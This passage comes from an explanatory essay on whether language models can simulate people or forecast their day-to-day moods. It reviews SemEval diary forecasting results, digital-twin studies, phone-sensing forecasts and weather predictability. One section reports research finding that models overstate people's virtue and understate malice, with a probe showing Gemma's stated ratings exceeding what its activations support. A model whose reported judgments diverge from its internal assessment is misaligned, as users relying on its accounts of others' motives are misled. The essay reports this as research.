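The first task includes some measures of emotion. In five collections of personal writing, the writers had also rated themselves on anger, anxiety, depression, empathy or personality. Chiron's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. A correlation of 0.39 still leaves about 85% of the variation between people unexplained. The average also combines passing emotions with lasting traits. Chiron treats a person's records as a single snapshot, and Ye and colleagues say that separating emotions from traits will require dated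 records.

Chiron predicted withheld answers correctly 50.4% of the time, averaged over 29 kinds of data, compared with 38.2% to 41.8% for the other models. For 25 of these kinds, Chiron had trained on other people's answers, so it could have learned which answers are common. On the four kinds that the researchers left out of this part of the training, Chiron scored 39.1% and the best other model scored 37.0%. Even this smaller lead may come partly from familiarity with the questionnaires, because the data for the first task seem to include three of the four. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone, so it is unclear how much of the 50.4% depends on knowing the person.

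Chiron's largest gains were in simulating groups. Psychologists often measure an experiment's effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups. A difference of half a point is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but 2.5 if it is 0.2. Simulated participants tend to give very similar answers, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes effects look far too large. In 15 experiments left out of training, the three commercial-scale models' estimates of effect size were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. Chiron's were off by 0.22, which is still as large as many real effects in psychology.

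### Errors that don't cancel out

Averaging removes differences between people, but not a mistake the model makes about nearly everyone. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. A survey of roughly ten people would estimate the human average about as well.

Some of these mistakes make people seem too rational. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. They also did not show some well-known biases, such as the tendency to choose a middle option because it looks like a compromise. The twins could show a bias when the experiment was famous, probably because the result was in their training data. For example, they reproduced people's preference for a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The twins were also more likely than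 the real participants to answer that people are fair and can be trusted.

Simulated people can be too competent in conversation as well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which language models played patients and consulted another model about their symptoms. The simulated patients identified the right conditions and the right next step more often than real participants who had consulted the same models. They were also much more alike. In 26 of 30 cases, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. Their average scores only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard, so the simulation did not work well even for predicting group averages.

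Models also seem to judge some people's motives too favourably. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. When the doctor reported this, Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated him higher than human readers did on concern for others, and lower on self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague. But Gemma rated a doctor who kept silent lower than people did on every motive, good or bad. Wu and Shi compare the overall pattern to a 2025 finding by other researchers that language models assume people are more rational than they are.

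Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts that stated a person's motive, to test whether Gemma represented suspicions that it left out of its answers. For the wish to harm, the probe's reading and Gemma's rating were both low and did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the model represented malice without reporting it. For concern for others, Gemma's rating was much higher than its activations seemed to justify. On a scale where 0 matches texts about selfish motives and 1 matches texts about concern for others, the probe's reading for a doctor who reported the fraud inside the clinic was 0.05, while Gemma's rating was 0.79.

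Gemma could recognize malice when the story gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8% to 16% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence saying that the employee had a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's explanations mentioned it. If a user asks why a coworker reported her to their manager, a model like this will probably not suggest spite unless she mentions a quarrel. However, the human readers were guessing about invented characters and may have been too suspicious.

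## Forecasting a person's mood from day to day

The woman who asked for help with the card may feel better tomorrow evening, or worse after her sister calls to talk about the new job. She hasn't yet written anything that would show how she feels then, so a forecaster has to rely on what she wrote before, how she rated her feelings, and perhaps what her phone recorded about her sleep and movements.

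### Momentary surveys and forecast skill

To study how moods change, researchers usually ask people how they feel at that moment, often several times a day for a week or more. Psychologists call this ecological momentary assessment or experience sampling. People miss some prompts because they are driving, sleeping or too upset to answer, so the missing ratings may differ from the recorded ones.

A mood forecast can be accurate without being useful. If someone nearly always rates her mood as 3 out of 4, anybody who has seen her earlier ratings can predict the next one. Researchers therefore compare a forecast with a simple rule, such as "same as last time" or "this person's average". The forecast's skill is the share of the rule's error that it removes:

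skill = 1 − (forecast's average error / rule's average error)

If the rule is off by 1.0 points on average and the forecast by 0.8, the skill is 0.2, or 20%. A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the rule, and a negative skill means it did worse.

Whether "same as last time" predicts mood better than the average does depends on carry-over, the correlation between mood at one measurement and at the next. If ratings have variance σ² and carry-over *c*, "same as last time" has an average squared error of 2(1 − c)σ², while always predicting the average has a squared error of σ². "Same as last time" is therefore better only if *c* is above 0.5. If *c* is 0.3, its squared error is 1.4 times as large, so a forecast could have a clearly lower error than "same as last time" and still be worse than predicting the average every time.

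### Estimating present feeling in the SemEval diaries

Much of the evidence on language models comes from SemEval, a yearly competition for language-processing systems. For Task 2 of the 2026 competition, Nikita Soni and colleagues released diary entries that US service-industry workers had written over several years in answer to the question "How are you feeling?" In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) describe the data and their system, which won both parts of the task that they entered.

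The training data contain 2,764 entries from 137 workers. About half are short essays and the rest are lists of feeling words. With each entry, the workers chose a point on a grid that recorded valence in five steps and arousal in three. The median worker contributed 14 entries, and 92% took part in only one of the seven two-week collection periods. Some workers gave the same rating every time or repeated the same text.

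In the first part, the systems had to estimate the ratings for each text. The organizers scored the systems by combining two correlations. The between-person correlation shows whether a system can tell who generally feels better than others, and the within-person correlation shows whether it can follow each person's ups and downs.

Between-person and within-person correlations can differ greatly, as Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) found in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, a study of the same data. They tested a rule that ignores the text and predicts the average of a person's last three ratings. For valence, its between-person correlation was 0.835 and its within-person correlation was −0.088. The rule could identify who was usually cheerful, but not when a person would be more or less cheerful than usual. Counting correct answers over all entries would have blurred this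 distinction. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) reports that this problem can even reverse a study's conclusions. In 17,000 daily diary transcripts from 238 people, with ratings of their post-traumatic stress symptoms, scoring each transcript separately sometimes led to the opposite result from scoring that took into account who wrote each one and when.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues used GPT-5 for the first part. For each new text, they showed the model 15 rated entries by the same person if the training data included any, and examples from other people if it didn't. GPT-5 then chose one of 15 labels, such as "Somewhat content", which the researchers converted into a number.

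| System | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with examples (winner) | 0.667 | 0.554 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the diaries | 0.661 | 0.450 |
| Organizers' formula fitted to BERT's activations | 0.557 | 0.299 |

The second row shows one of Noor and colleagues' systems, which combines DistilBERT, a small and much older language model, with a list of numbers it learns for each person. It estimated valence about as well as GPT-5 did, so GPT-5's advantage was mainly in arousal. Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to people whose earlier entries the model could learn from.

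In their preliminary tests with GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, a person's own entries were only slightly more useful than other people's. With 15 examples, the valence score was 0.647 with the person's own entries and 0.629 with random ones, but another version that used other people's entries scored higher, at 0.657.

One person wrote the diary entry "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" but chose only the middle step for valence, or pleasantness. The model predicted the highest step, as most readers would, when it saw other people's entries, but correctly predicted the middle one when it saw this person's earlier entries. It had learned something about this person, though perhaps not about their feelings. The grid counts "Active" as high in arousal and neutral in valence, so a cheerful, energetic person who picked that word would get a neutral valence score.

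The estimates were least accurate for strong feelings. Noor and colleagues' best system was off by an average of 0.29 points when the writer had chosen the middle step for arousal, and by 0.80 when the writer had chosen the highest. High arousal was rare in the diaries, and the system's estimates tended towards the middle.

### Forecasting the next change

In the second part of the task, the systems had to predict how much a person's valence and arousal would change between the latest rating and the next one. Fourteen teams took part. The test set had only 46 people, with one change to predict for each.

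Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this part without using any text. They trained a small network on each person's last one or two ratings, the most recent change, and two to four numbers the network learned for each person. The table compares it with simpler methods on the test data. "Error" is how far off the predictions were on average, in grid steps, and "skill" is relative to "same as last time".

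| Forecast | Valence: correlation | Valence: error | Valence: skill | Arousal: correlation | Arousal: error | Arousal: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last time | none | 1.261 | 0% | none | 0.696 | 0% |
| Formula using the latest rating | 0.615 | 1.168 | 7% | 0.670 | 0.638 | 8% |
| Formula using the latest rating and text | 0.430 | 1.251 | 1% | 0.405 | 0.708 | −2% |
| Winning system | 0.675 | 1.118 | 11% | 0.683 | 0.689 | 1% |

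The formula in the second row, one of the organizers' baselines, uses only the latest rating to predict the change, and its correlations are almost as high as the winner's. Measured against this formula instead of "same as last time", the winner's skill was about 4% for valence (1 − 1.118/1.168) and −8% for arousal (1 − 0.689/0.638).

For arousal, the winning system had the higher correlation but the larger error. This is possible because correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. If a system predicts every change to be twice as large as it turns out to be, its correlation is perfect but its error is considerable. Forecasting how a person will feel requires getting the size right too.

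With 46 people, chance also has a large influence on the scores. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the valence correlation is about 0.48 to 0.81 for the winner and 0.40 to 0.77 for the formula. Both made predictions for the same people, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the overlapping intervals suggest. Even so, Hryhoryeva and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on the leaderboard, because scores varied substantially after minor changes to the data. In their preliminary tests, the valence correlation ranged from 0.531 to 0.626 depending on how many past ratings the network used and how many numbers it learned for each person.

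Noor and colleagues later tested seven systems of their own on the same 46 people. They report a valence error of 1.051 for the system they recommend, which would be a skill of 17% against "same as last time". However, they also report an error of 1.116 for the component that makes that system's valence forecasts, which would be a skill of 11%, the same as the winner's. The recommended system's arousal error of 0.645 was slightly larger than that of the organizers' formula.

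### Why the latest rating predicts the change so well

When a single number predicts mood with a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7, most of that correlation comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that moods follow a predictable course.

Rolling a die works the same way. After a six, the next roll will probably be lower, and after a one, it will probably be higher. Someone who knows only the last roll can therefore predict the change quite well, although the rolls are independent and nobody can predict the next number.

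The size of the effect follows from the carry-over. Let *y* be the latest rating and *y′* the next, and suppose that both have variance σ² and that the correlation between them is *c*. The covariance between the latest rating and the change is

cov(y, y′ − y) = cσ² − σ² = −(1 − c)σ²

and the variance of the change is 2(1 − c)σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = −√((1 − c)/2)

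If *c* is 0, as with the die, the correlation is −0.71. A formula that predicts a fall after a high rating and a rise after a low one reverses the sign, so it scores 0.71 without any information about how the person will feel. The score falls as carry-over increases. At a carry-over of 0.5, the next mood would be much easier to predict, but the formula would score only 0.5 for predicting the change.

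The expression is an illustration, because real ratings only roughly meet its assumptions. In addition, *c* must describe the same comparison as the score. The task correlates predicted and actual changes across the 46 people, with one change for each, so *c* should be the carry-over across different people's ratings. Noor and colleagues found this to be 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal in the diaries as a whole, for which the expression gives 0.58 and 0.62. The organizers' formula scored slightly higher, at 0.615 and 0.670, but chance could easily explain differences of this size.

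One diary shows how the formula can correctly predict the direction of a mood change without any information about its cause. The writer felt content and calm while doing schoolwork, and chose the highest valence. About seven hours later, they felt unwell and dizzy, and chose the lowest. With a carry-over of 0.337 and an average near the middle of the scale, the best formula of this kind would have predicted a fall of about 1.3 steps. The actual fall was four steps. The forecast would have been the same if the writer had stayed well.

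Errors are a better guide than correlations here. Because the latest rating is known, an error of one step in the predicted change is also an error of one step in the predicted mood. The table uses absolute errors, and by that measure neither the formula nor the winning system was much better than assuming no change. Regression to the mean should have given the formula a larger advantage in squared error. Assuming no change probably does better in absolute error because people often choose exactly the same step twice.

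### How much of a mood carries over

When Noor and colleagues calculated carry-over separately for each person, it averaged close to zero (0.004 for valence and −0.049 for arousal). The carry-over of 0.337 therefore doesn't mean that a good mood in the morning usually lasts into the afternoon.

The explanation is that some people consistently rate themselves higher than others do. This creates a correlation between one rating and the next across the group, even if each person's mood fluctuates at random. If moods did fluctuate at random, the group's carry-over would equal the share of variation that comes from stable differences between people. Noor and colleagues put this share at 32.7% for valence, very close to the carry-over of 0.337. The correlation also fell only slightly over longer intervals, to 0.281 between ratings three entries apart, as expected if it reflected stable differences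 between people more than recent events. For arousal, the match was less close, with a stable share of 16.4% and a carry-over of 0.239.

These figures probably understate how long moods last. Short series tend to produce estimates of carry-over that are too low, and half of the people in the training data had 14 entries or fewer. The entries were also unevenly spaced, with a median gap of six and a half hours but some gaps of months, which is longer than anyone would expect a mood to last.

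If each person's mood really carries over this weakly, the natural baseline would be that person's own average, which neither of the organizers' baselines for this part uses. The numbers that the winning network learned for each person may have served the same purpose, since they could encode that someone usually feels good. That would be useful to know about a person, but it wouldn't require understanding what changes their mood.

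### Whether reading the diary helps

Adding text to the organizers' formula reduced its correlation from 0.615 to 0.430 for valence and from 0.670 to 0.405 for arousal. Noor and colleagues' own system reached only 0.316 for valence with text, and removing the text raised this by 0.365. They conclude that estimating a present feeling depends mainly on language, while forecasting a change depends mainly on earlier ratings.

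The second half of this conclusion follows partly from how the task defines a change. The systems had to predict the difference between the latest rating and another number, so any method that gives the latest rating less weight will predict less accurately. Adding text could easily reduce that weight. DistilBERT turns each entry into 768 numbers, and the training data contain only about 2,600 changes, so a system can pick up many accidental patterns. An entry about how someone feels now also repeats much of what the rating already shows.

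Text reduced the accuracy of Hryhoryeva and colleagues' network much less than it did in the other studies. On the development data, which the teams used to compare versions of their systems, the network's best correlation for valence was 0.621 with text and 0.626 without. For arousal, it was 0.610 with text and 0.654 without. The large losses in the other studies therefore seem to come from how those systems used the text, and they are weak evidence that diaries contain no information about future moods.

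Prompting a language model avoids fitting hundreds of numbers to a small data set. Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave a model 20 examples and asked it to predict the next change as a number. On the development data, its correlations were 0.469 for valence and 0.607 for arousal. The formula that used only the latest rating did better, at 0.520 and 0.609. Asking the model for an emotion label instead of a number gave worse results.

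However, the prompted model's average error was slightly smaller than the formula's, by about 5% for valence (0.934 compared with 0.987) and 1% for arousal (0.628 compared with 0.635). So language models lost to the one-number formula on the official ranking measure but not on average error. The differences are small enough that neither result is much evidence about which method is better.

Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, tested the newer models Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Dinh let a language model adjust the forecasts of a formula that predicts a return towards the average, but the adjustments made the forecasts worse. The predicted changes had a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 1.73 for the real changes. Forecasts should vary less than the real changes, because an unsure forecaster should stay closer to the average. But well-calibrated forecasts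 with a correlation of 0.6 would still have a standard deviation of about 1.0. Dinh didn't train the models on the diaries, so they had no way to learn how widely these people's ratings usually swing.

### Slower changes

In another forecasting part of the competition, teams predicted how a person's general level of valence and arousal would change over a longer period. Language models may have been more useful here. When Dinh had a model reason step by step before giving a number, the correlation for valence rose from −0.185 to 0.129, and the average error fell from 0.899 to 0.422. That correlation is still very low, and the system did worse than the ones other teams had trained on the diaries.

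The winners of this part, Ho, Bui and colleagues (2026), did use text. In *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, they fed a language model's activations into a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. To predict the next change, where they came third, they used time-series forecasting instead. This fits the idea that text helps more with slow changes than with fast ones, but their win doesn't show how well the same system would have done without text.

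Hryhoryeva and colleagues cite earlier research by their co-author Hamidreza Jamalabadi and others, which found that most variation in emotional well-being occurs over weeks rather than from day to day. A two-week diary can't show much of that variation. If someone becomes depressed over three months, their ratings in any single fortnight might look like random fluctuation.

### Forecasts from phone data

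Phones can record behaviour for years without their owners having to write anything. A few years ago, researchers began testing whether language models could use such records. In 2024, for example, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues had models estimate university students' feelings from smartphone data, which is easier than forecasting them, and reported promising results.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, made forecasts from a much longer record, covering 215 students at Dartmouth College between 2017 and 2022. A phone app logged the students' sleep, movement, phone use and other behaviour, and the students reported symptoms of anxiety and depression in a weekly survey. The systems used one week's behaviour to predict whether a student's symptoms at the end of the following week would be normal,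 mild, moderate or severe.

Of the 24,778 samples, 62% were normal and only 4% were severe, so always answering "normal" would be right 62% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four categories. Always answering "normal" would score about 0.19 on this measure.

The best result was 0.58, from a transformer (the type of network that language models also use) trained on the phone data. Traditional statistical methods did well on the normal category but had trouble with mild and moderate symptoms. The language models, GPT-4.1 and three sizes of the open model Qwen3, generally did worse than both. They did better with a few worked examples in the prompt than with no examples or brief training on the data. Feng and colleagues attribute the language models' weaker results to a limited ability to handle numbers and their order in time. Most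 of the methods improved when the researchers replaced detailed measurements with a few summaries.

Personal data made the largest difference. The deep-learning systems' macro-F1 rose by more than 0.3 when they could learn a separate list of numbers for each student, as the SemEval systems did. The gain was especially clear for severe symptoms.

The systems may have learned how each student's behaviour reveals an approaching crisis, for example that one student sleeps more before a bad week and another sleeps less. But they could also have produced the same results by learning only which students usually report severe symptoms, which would catch many severe cases without any phone data. Comparing the systems with a rule that repeats each student's most common category, or last week's, would separate the two explanations, but Feng and colleagues don't list such a rule among their methods.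 The rule would fail when a student who has always been well starts to become ill, which is the case that matters most to a clinic.

The forecasts also concern symptoms over about a week, which change more slowly than the feelings in the SemEval diaries. Comparing a macro-F1 of 0.58 with a correlation of 0.67 therefore can't show whether phones or diaries are the better source.

### Plans and other context

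The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2026 or before, and only Dinh's abstract reports forecasts from more than one of them. The studies also gave the models little information. In the competition, they received a few sentences at a time from people who had been asked how they felt. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, by contrast, may have told it about an exam on Thursday, a parent in hospital or an ongoing quarrel. Unexpected events would still limit any forecast.

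Some diary entries mention plans. One worker came home from the gym feeling "calm, sleepy and relaxed", rated their arousal at the lowest step, and wrote that they were excited about a Halloween party that night. Five hours later, their arousal was one step higher. A language model that had read about the party could have predicted this, but so could the formula that uses only the latest rating, because arousal at the lowest step can't fall further. To find out whether a model uses people's plans, researchers would need cases where knowing the plans leads to a different prediction from the formula's, such as someone who is already in high spirits an hour before a party.

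## Why mood may be harder to predict than weather

Weather forecasters also compare their forecasts with simple rules, such as "same as today" or "the average for this date". They easily beat these rules several days ahead, whereas mood forecasters struggle to beat them a few hours ahead. Some of that difference comes from decades of investment in satellites and computers, but moods may also be harder to predict by nature.

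### How weather forecasting works

Weather forecasters start with known physics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air move, and other laws describe how air warms, cools and carries water. The main model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres wide. It calculates how each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

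The model also has to start from the current state of the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*, the centre receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments. Forecasters build the starting state by slightly adjusting the previous short forecast until it closely matches the new measurements, allowing for errors in both, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the method explains.

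This means that new measurements test the model every day. In 30 years, the range of useful forecasts for large weather systems outside the tropics grew from about seven days to about ten, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*

### Why the forecasts fail after about two weeks

Even a model with the right equations goes wrong eventually, because small errors in its starting data grow. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from that figure, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025).

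Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.5 °C, the error doubles every five days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 4 °C. The error has to double three times, so the forecast lasts 15 days. If it started with an error of 0.25 °C, the error would have to double four times, and the forecast would last 20 days. By this reasoning, forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked by measuring more precisely.

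The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that they could not, because smaller errors grow faster. As Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains, errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside a cloud double faster still. Palmer imagines a model that forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of its boxes lets it follow smaller features, but if errors in those features grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

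7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The forecast never lasts longer than 14 days, however small the boxes become. As of 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations behave this way, but experiments with weather models suggest a similar limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran ECMWF's model several times from starting data that differed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty. For day 15, one run predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. Northern Europe actually had a severe cold spell, and temperatures in most of the United States were near normal.

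They estimate that a tenfold improvement in the starting data would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. If errors of every size took five days to double, the same improvement would add almost 17 days, because an error must double about 3.3 times to grow tenfold. The much smaller estimated gain fits Lorenz's argument.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for small changes to the starting data that would make forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, match the weather that followed. The changes reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of cases the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. But the search requires knowing the later weather, so nobody can use it to make a real forecast.

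The changes may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting data into a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting data, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. Palmer also describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig in which an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

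### AI weather models in 2026

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from one, called AIFS, in 2025. According to *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier), its errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF introduced a second version in May 2026.

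Google released its newest weather model in September and uses it in Search and Maps (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). That same month, Lowry reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted the year's storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026).

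These gains are large for a field that usually improves by a few percent at a time, but they are mostly in forecasts for the first two weeks. Haiden and Chevallier found only a marginally significant improvement in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for the third and fourth weeks.

### How people differ from the atmosphere

Psychologists have no agreed equations for mood. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes several ways to predict emotional reactions, including economic decision models, hand-written rules, simulated agents and language models. According to the paper, these methods vary widely in how they represent a person's mind.

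GraphCast, an AI weather model, still relies indirectly on physical equations, because it learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather that researchers made by fitting measurements to a physics-based model. Its training data cover 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere at the model's six-hour spacing. No comparable record exists of what anybody has felt, and the median worker in the SemEval diaries contributed 14 entries.

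Mood is also harder to check than temperature. A meteorologist who doubts a thermometer can put another one beside it, but only the person herself can report how she feels. *Choose or Fuse Enriching Data Views with Multi label Emotion Dynamics* points out that one person may not recognize another's scale for anger. Asking more often helps only up to a point, because a survey every ten minutes will soon annoy the person answering it.

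Many causes of a person's mood don't appear in any record of that person. In a global weather model, a storm that will reach Ireland on Friday is often already developing somewhere in Monday's data. But a woman's mood tomorrow may depend on whether her sister calls, which depends on the sister's day at work, which depends on other people. Predicting the woman's mood from her diary alone is like forecasting a town's weather using only measurements from that town.

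Differences between people make the shortage of data worse. Air follows the same physical laws over Norway and Japan, so measurements from one country can improve forecasts for the other. Mood ratings from people who enjoy surprise parties are much less useful for predicting the mood of Ben, who dislikes such parties.

People also change: if the woman becomes depressed or has a baby, her usual mood and the things that affect it may both shift, making her old ratings a worse guide. AI weather models have a related weakness in conditions they have not seen before. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based model did better in such cases. Mood forecasters have no equivalent model to fall back on.

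Finally, people can react to a forecast. Suppose that the woman's mood tomorrow will be 3 out of 10 if nobody tells her anything. If she hears a forecast below 5, she arranges to see friends, which raises her mood by half the difference between the forecast and 5. A forecast of 3 would then be wrong, because hearing it would raise her mood to 4. The forecaster can allow for this by looking for a forecast *p* that remains true after she hears it:

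p = 3 + (5 − p)/2, which gives p ≈ 3.7

Such a forecast always exists when the reaction is gradual, as it is here, but it may not exist when the reaction is sudden. Suppose that any forecast below 4 makes her call a friend, which lifts her mood to 5, and that otherwise she stays at 3. Every forecast below 4 is then too low, and every forecast of 4 or more is too high. This problem arises only if she hears the forecast or somebody acts on it. A researcher can avoid it by keeping the forecast secret, but it still affects a chatbot that becomes more consoling whenever it predicts a bad evening.

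### Two limits on mood forecasts

How quickly a mood forecast loses its value depends on the carry-over. In the simplest model, a person's mood *m* has a long-term average *μ*, and a fraction *c* of any departure from it survives until the next survey:

m(next) − μ = c × (m(now) − μ) + new influences

After two surveys, a fraction c² of the original departure is left, and after *h* surveys, c^h. Because the new influences are unpredictable, the best forecast has a correlation of c^h with the actual mood. The square of this correlation, c^(2h), is the share of the variance that the forecast explains.

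| Carry-over | One survey ahead | Two surveys ahead | Three surveys ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

With three surveys a day and a carry-over of 0.4 from one survey to the next, this morning's mood barely helps predict tomorrow morning's. This limit applies only if the last mood contains everything useful about the next one, so a forecaster who also knows about tomorrow's exam may do better.

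The second limit comes from the ratings. Someone who feels exactly the same on two occasions may choose different points on the scale. If random errors of this kind cause 30% of the variance in the ratings, their reliability is 0.7. A forecaster cannot predict the random part, so even a perfect forecast of the underlying mood would have a correlation with the ratings of only

√0.7 ≈ 0.84

If the ratings have a standard deviation of one step, this perfect forecast would still typically miss by about √0.3 ≈ 0.55 steps.

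Unreliable ratings also make moods look less lasting than they are. With random error in each rating, the measured carry-over between ratings is the true carry-over multiplied by the reliability. If a researcher measures a carry-over of 0.4 and the reliability is 0.7, the true carry-over is 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. The correlation two surveys ahead would then be 0.7 × 0.57² ≈ 0.23 instead of 0.4² = 0.16, and the latest rating would explain 5% of the variance instead of 2.6%. A forecast based on several past ratings could do somewhat better, because some of the random errors would cancel out.

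### The case that moods are predictable

Moods tend to return to a personal baseline, which keeps forecast errors from growing indefinitely. If the carry-over from one survey to the next is 0.4, the best forecast for the next survey has a typical error of √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.92 standard deviations. For a survey next month, the typical error is 1 standard deviation, which is only slightly worse, mainly because the forecast for the next survey is already poor.

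Many people's moods also follow daily and weekly cycles. Someone who is usually tired on Monday mornings and cheerful on Friday evenings is partly predictable from the calendar, even if her carry-over is low. A forecaster would need ratings from at least a few weeks to separate her cycle from chance.

People also seem to know how one emotion tends to lead to another. In 2017, Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir used existing collections of momentary surveys to calculate how often each emotion followed each of the others, such as how often excited people were happy at the next survey. They then told online participants only a person's current emotion and asked how likely each other emotion was to come next. Thornton's *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* reports that the participants' ratings correlated with the real rates in all five collections. Participants could have done fairly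 well by assuming that similar emotions follow each other, but this did not fully explain their accuracy. Princeton University's *People prove adept predicting emotional transitions* (2017) reports that participants did better than chance up to two transitions ahead.

These results are weaker evidence about individuals, because the participants predicted rates averaged over many people. Someone can similarly know that April is a rainy month without knowing whether it will rain next Tuesday. But Thornton points out that the participants knew nothing about the person or the situation, while people making such predictions in real life usually know about both.

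People also seem to expect this knowledge to lose its value quickly. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to rate the likelihood of changes between 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days. Their ratings became more uncertain as the interval grew. The study didn't test whether they were right, but low carry-over would produce this pattern.

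### What detailed records of people's lives could predict

One way to overcome the shortage of data is to collect much more about each person. The largest test of that idea concerned life outcomes, not moods. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The data contained 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and included interviews with parents, teachers and the children.

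The organizers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the best teams. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the actual outcomes, so a more sophisticated algorithm would probably not have helped much.

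To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term being predicted he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games instead of working. Nobody could have recorded this when he was nine. Other important facts existed at the time, but the survey missed them or recorded them too roughly. One girl, Hennessey, described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option, which hardly conveyed how much they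 fought.

Learning error comes from not knowing the true average outcome for people with a given set of answers. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error but makes learning harder. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a formula with 1,000 variables and every interaction between two of them would require estimating 500,500 numbers, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. Something similar may have happened in the SemEval competition, where adding the diary text made some forecasts worse.

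These results don't transfer directly to moods, because a forecast of tomorrow's mood leaves one day for unexpected events instead of six years. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that prediction may work better over periods as short as a day, or when an outcome's earlier value is a good guide to its later one. Tomorrow's mood is only a day away, but in the diaries, today's mood is a poor guide to it.

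### What "harder" means

An error of 2 °C can't be compared directly with an error of one step on a mood scale. The fairest comparison is probably how much of the departure from normal each forecast explains, where "normal" is the average for the place and season for weather, and the person's own average for mood.

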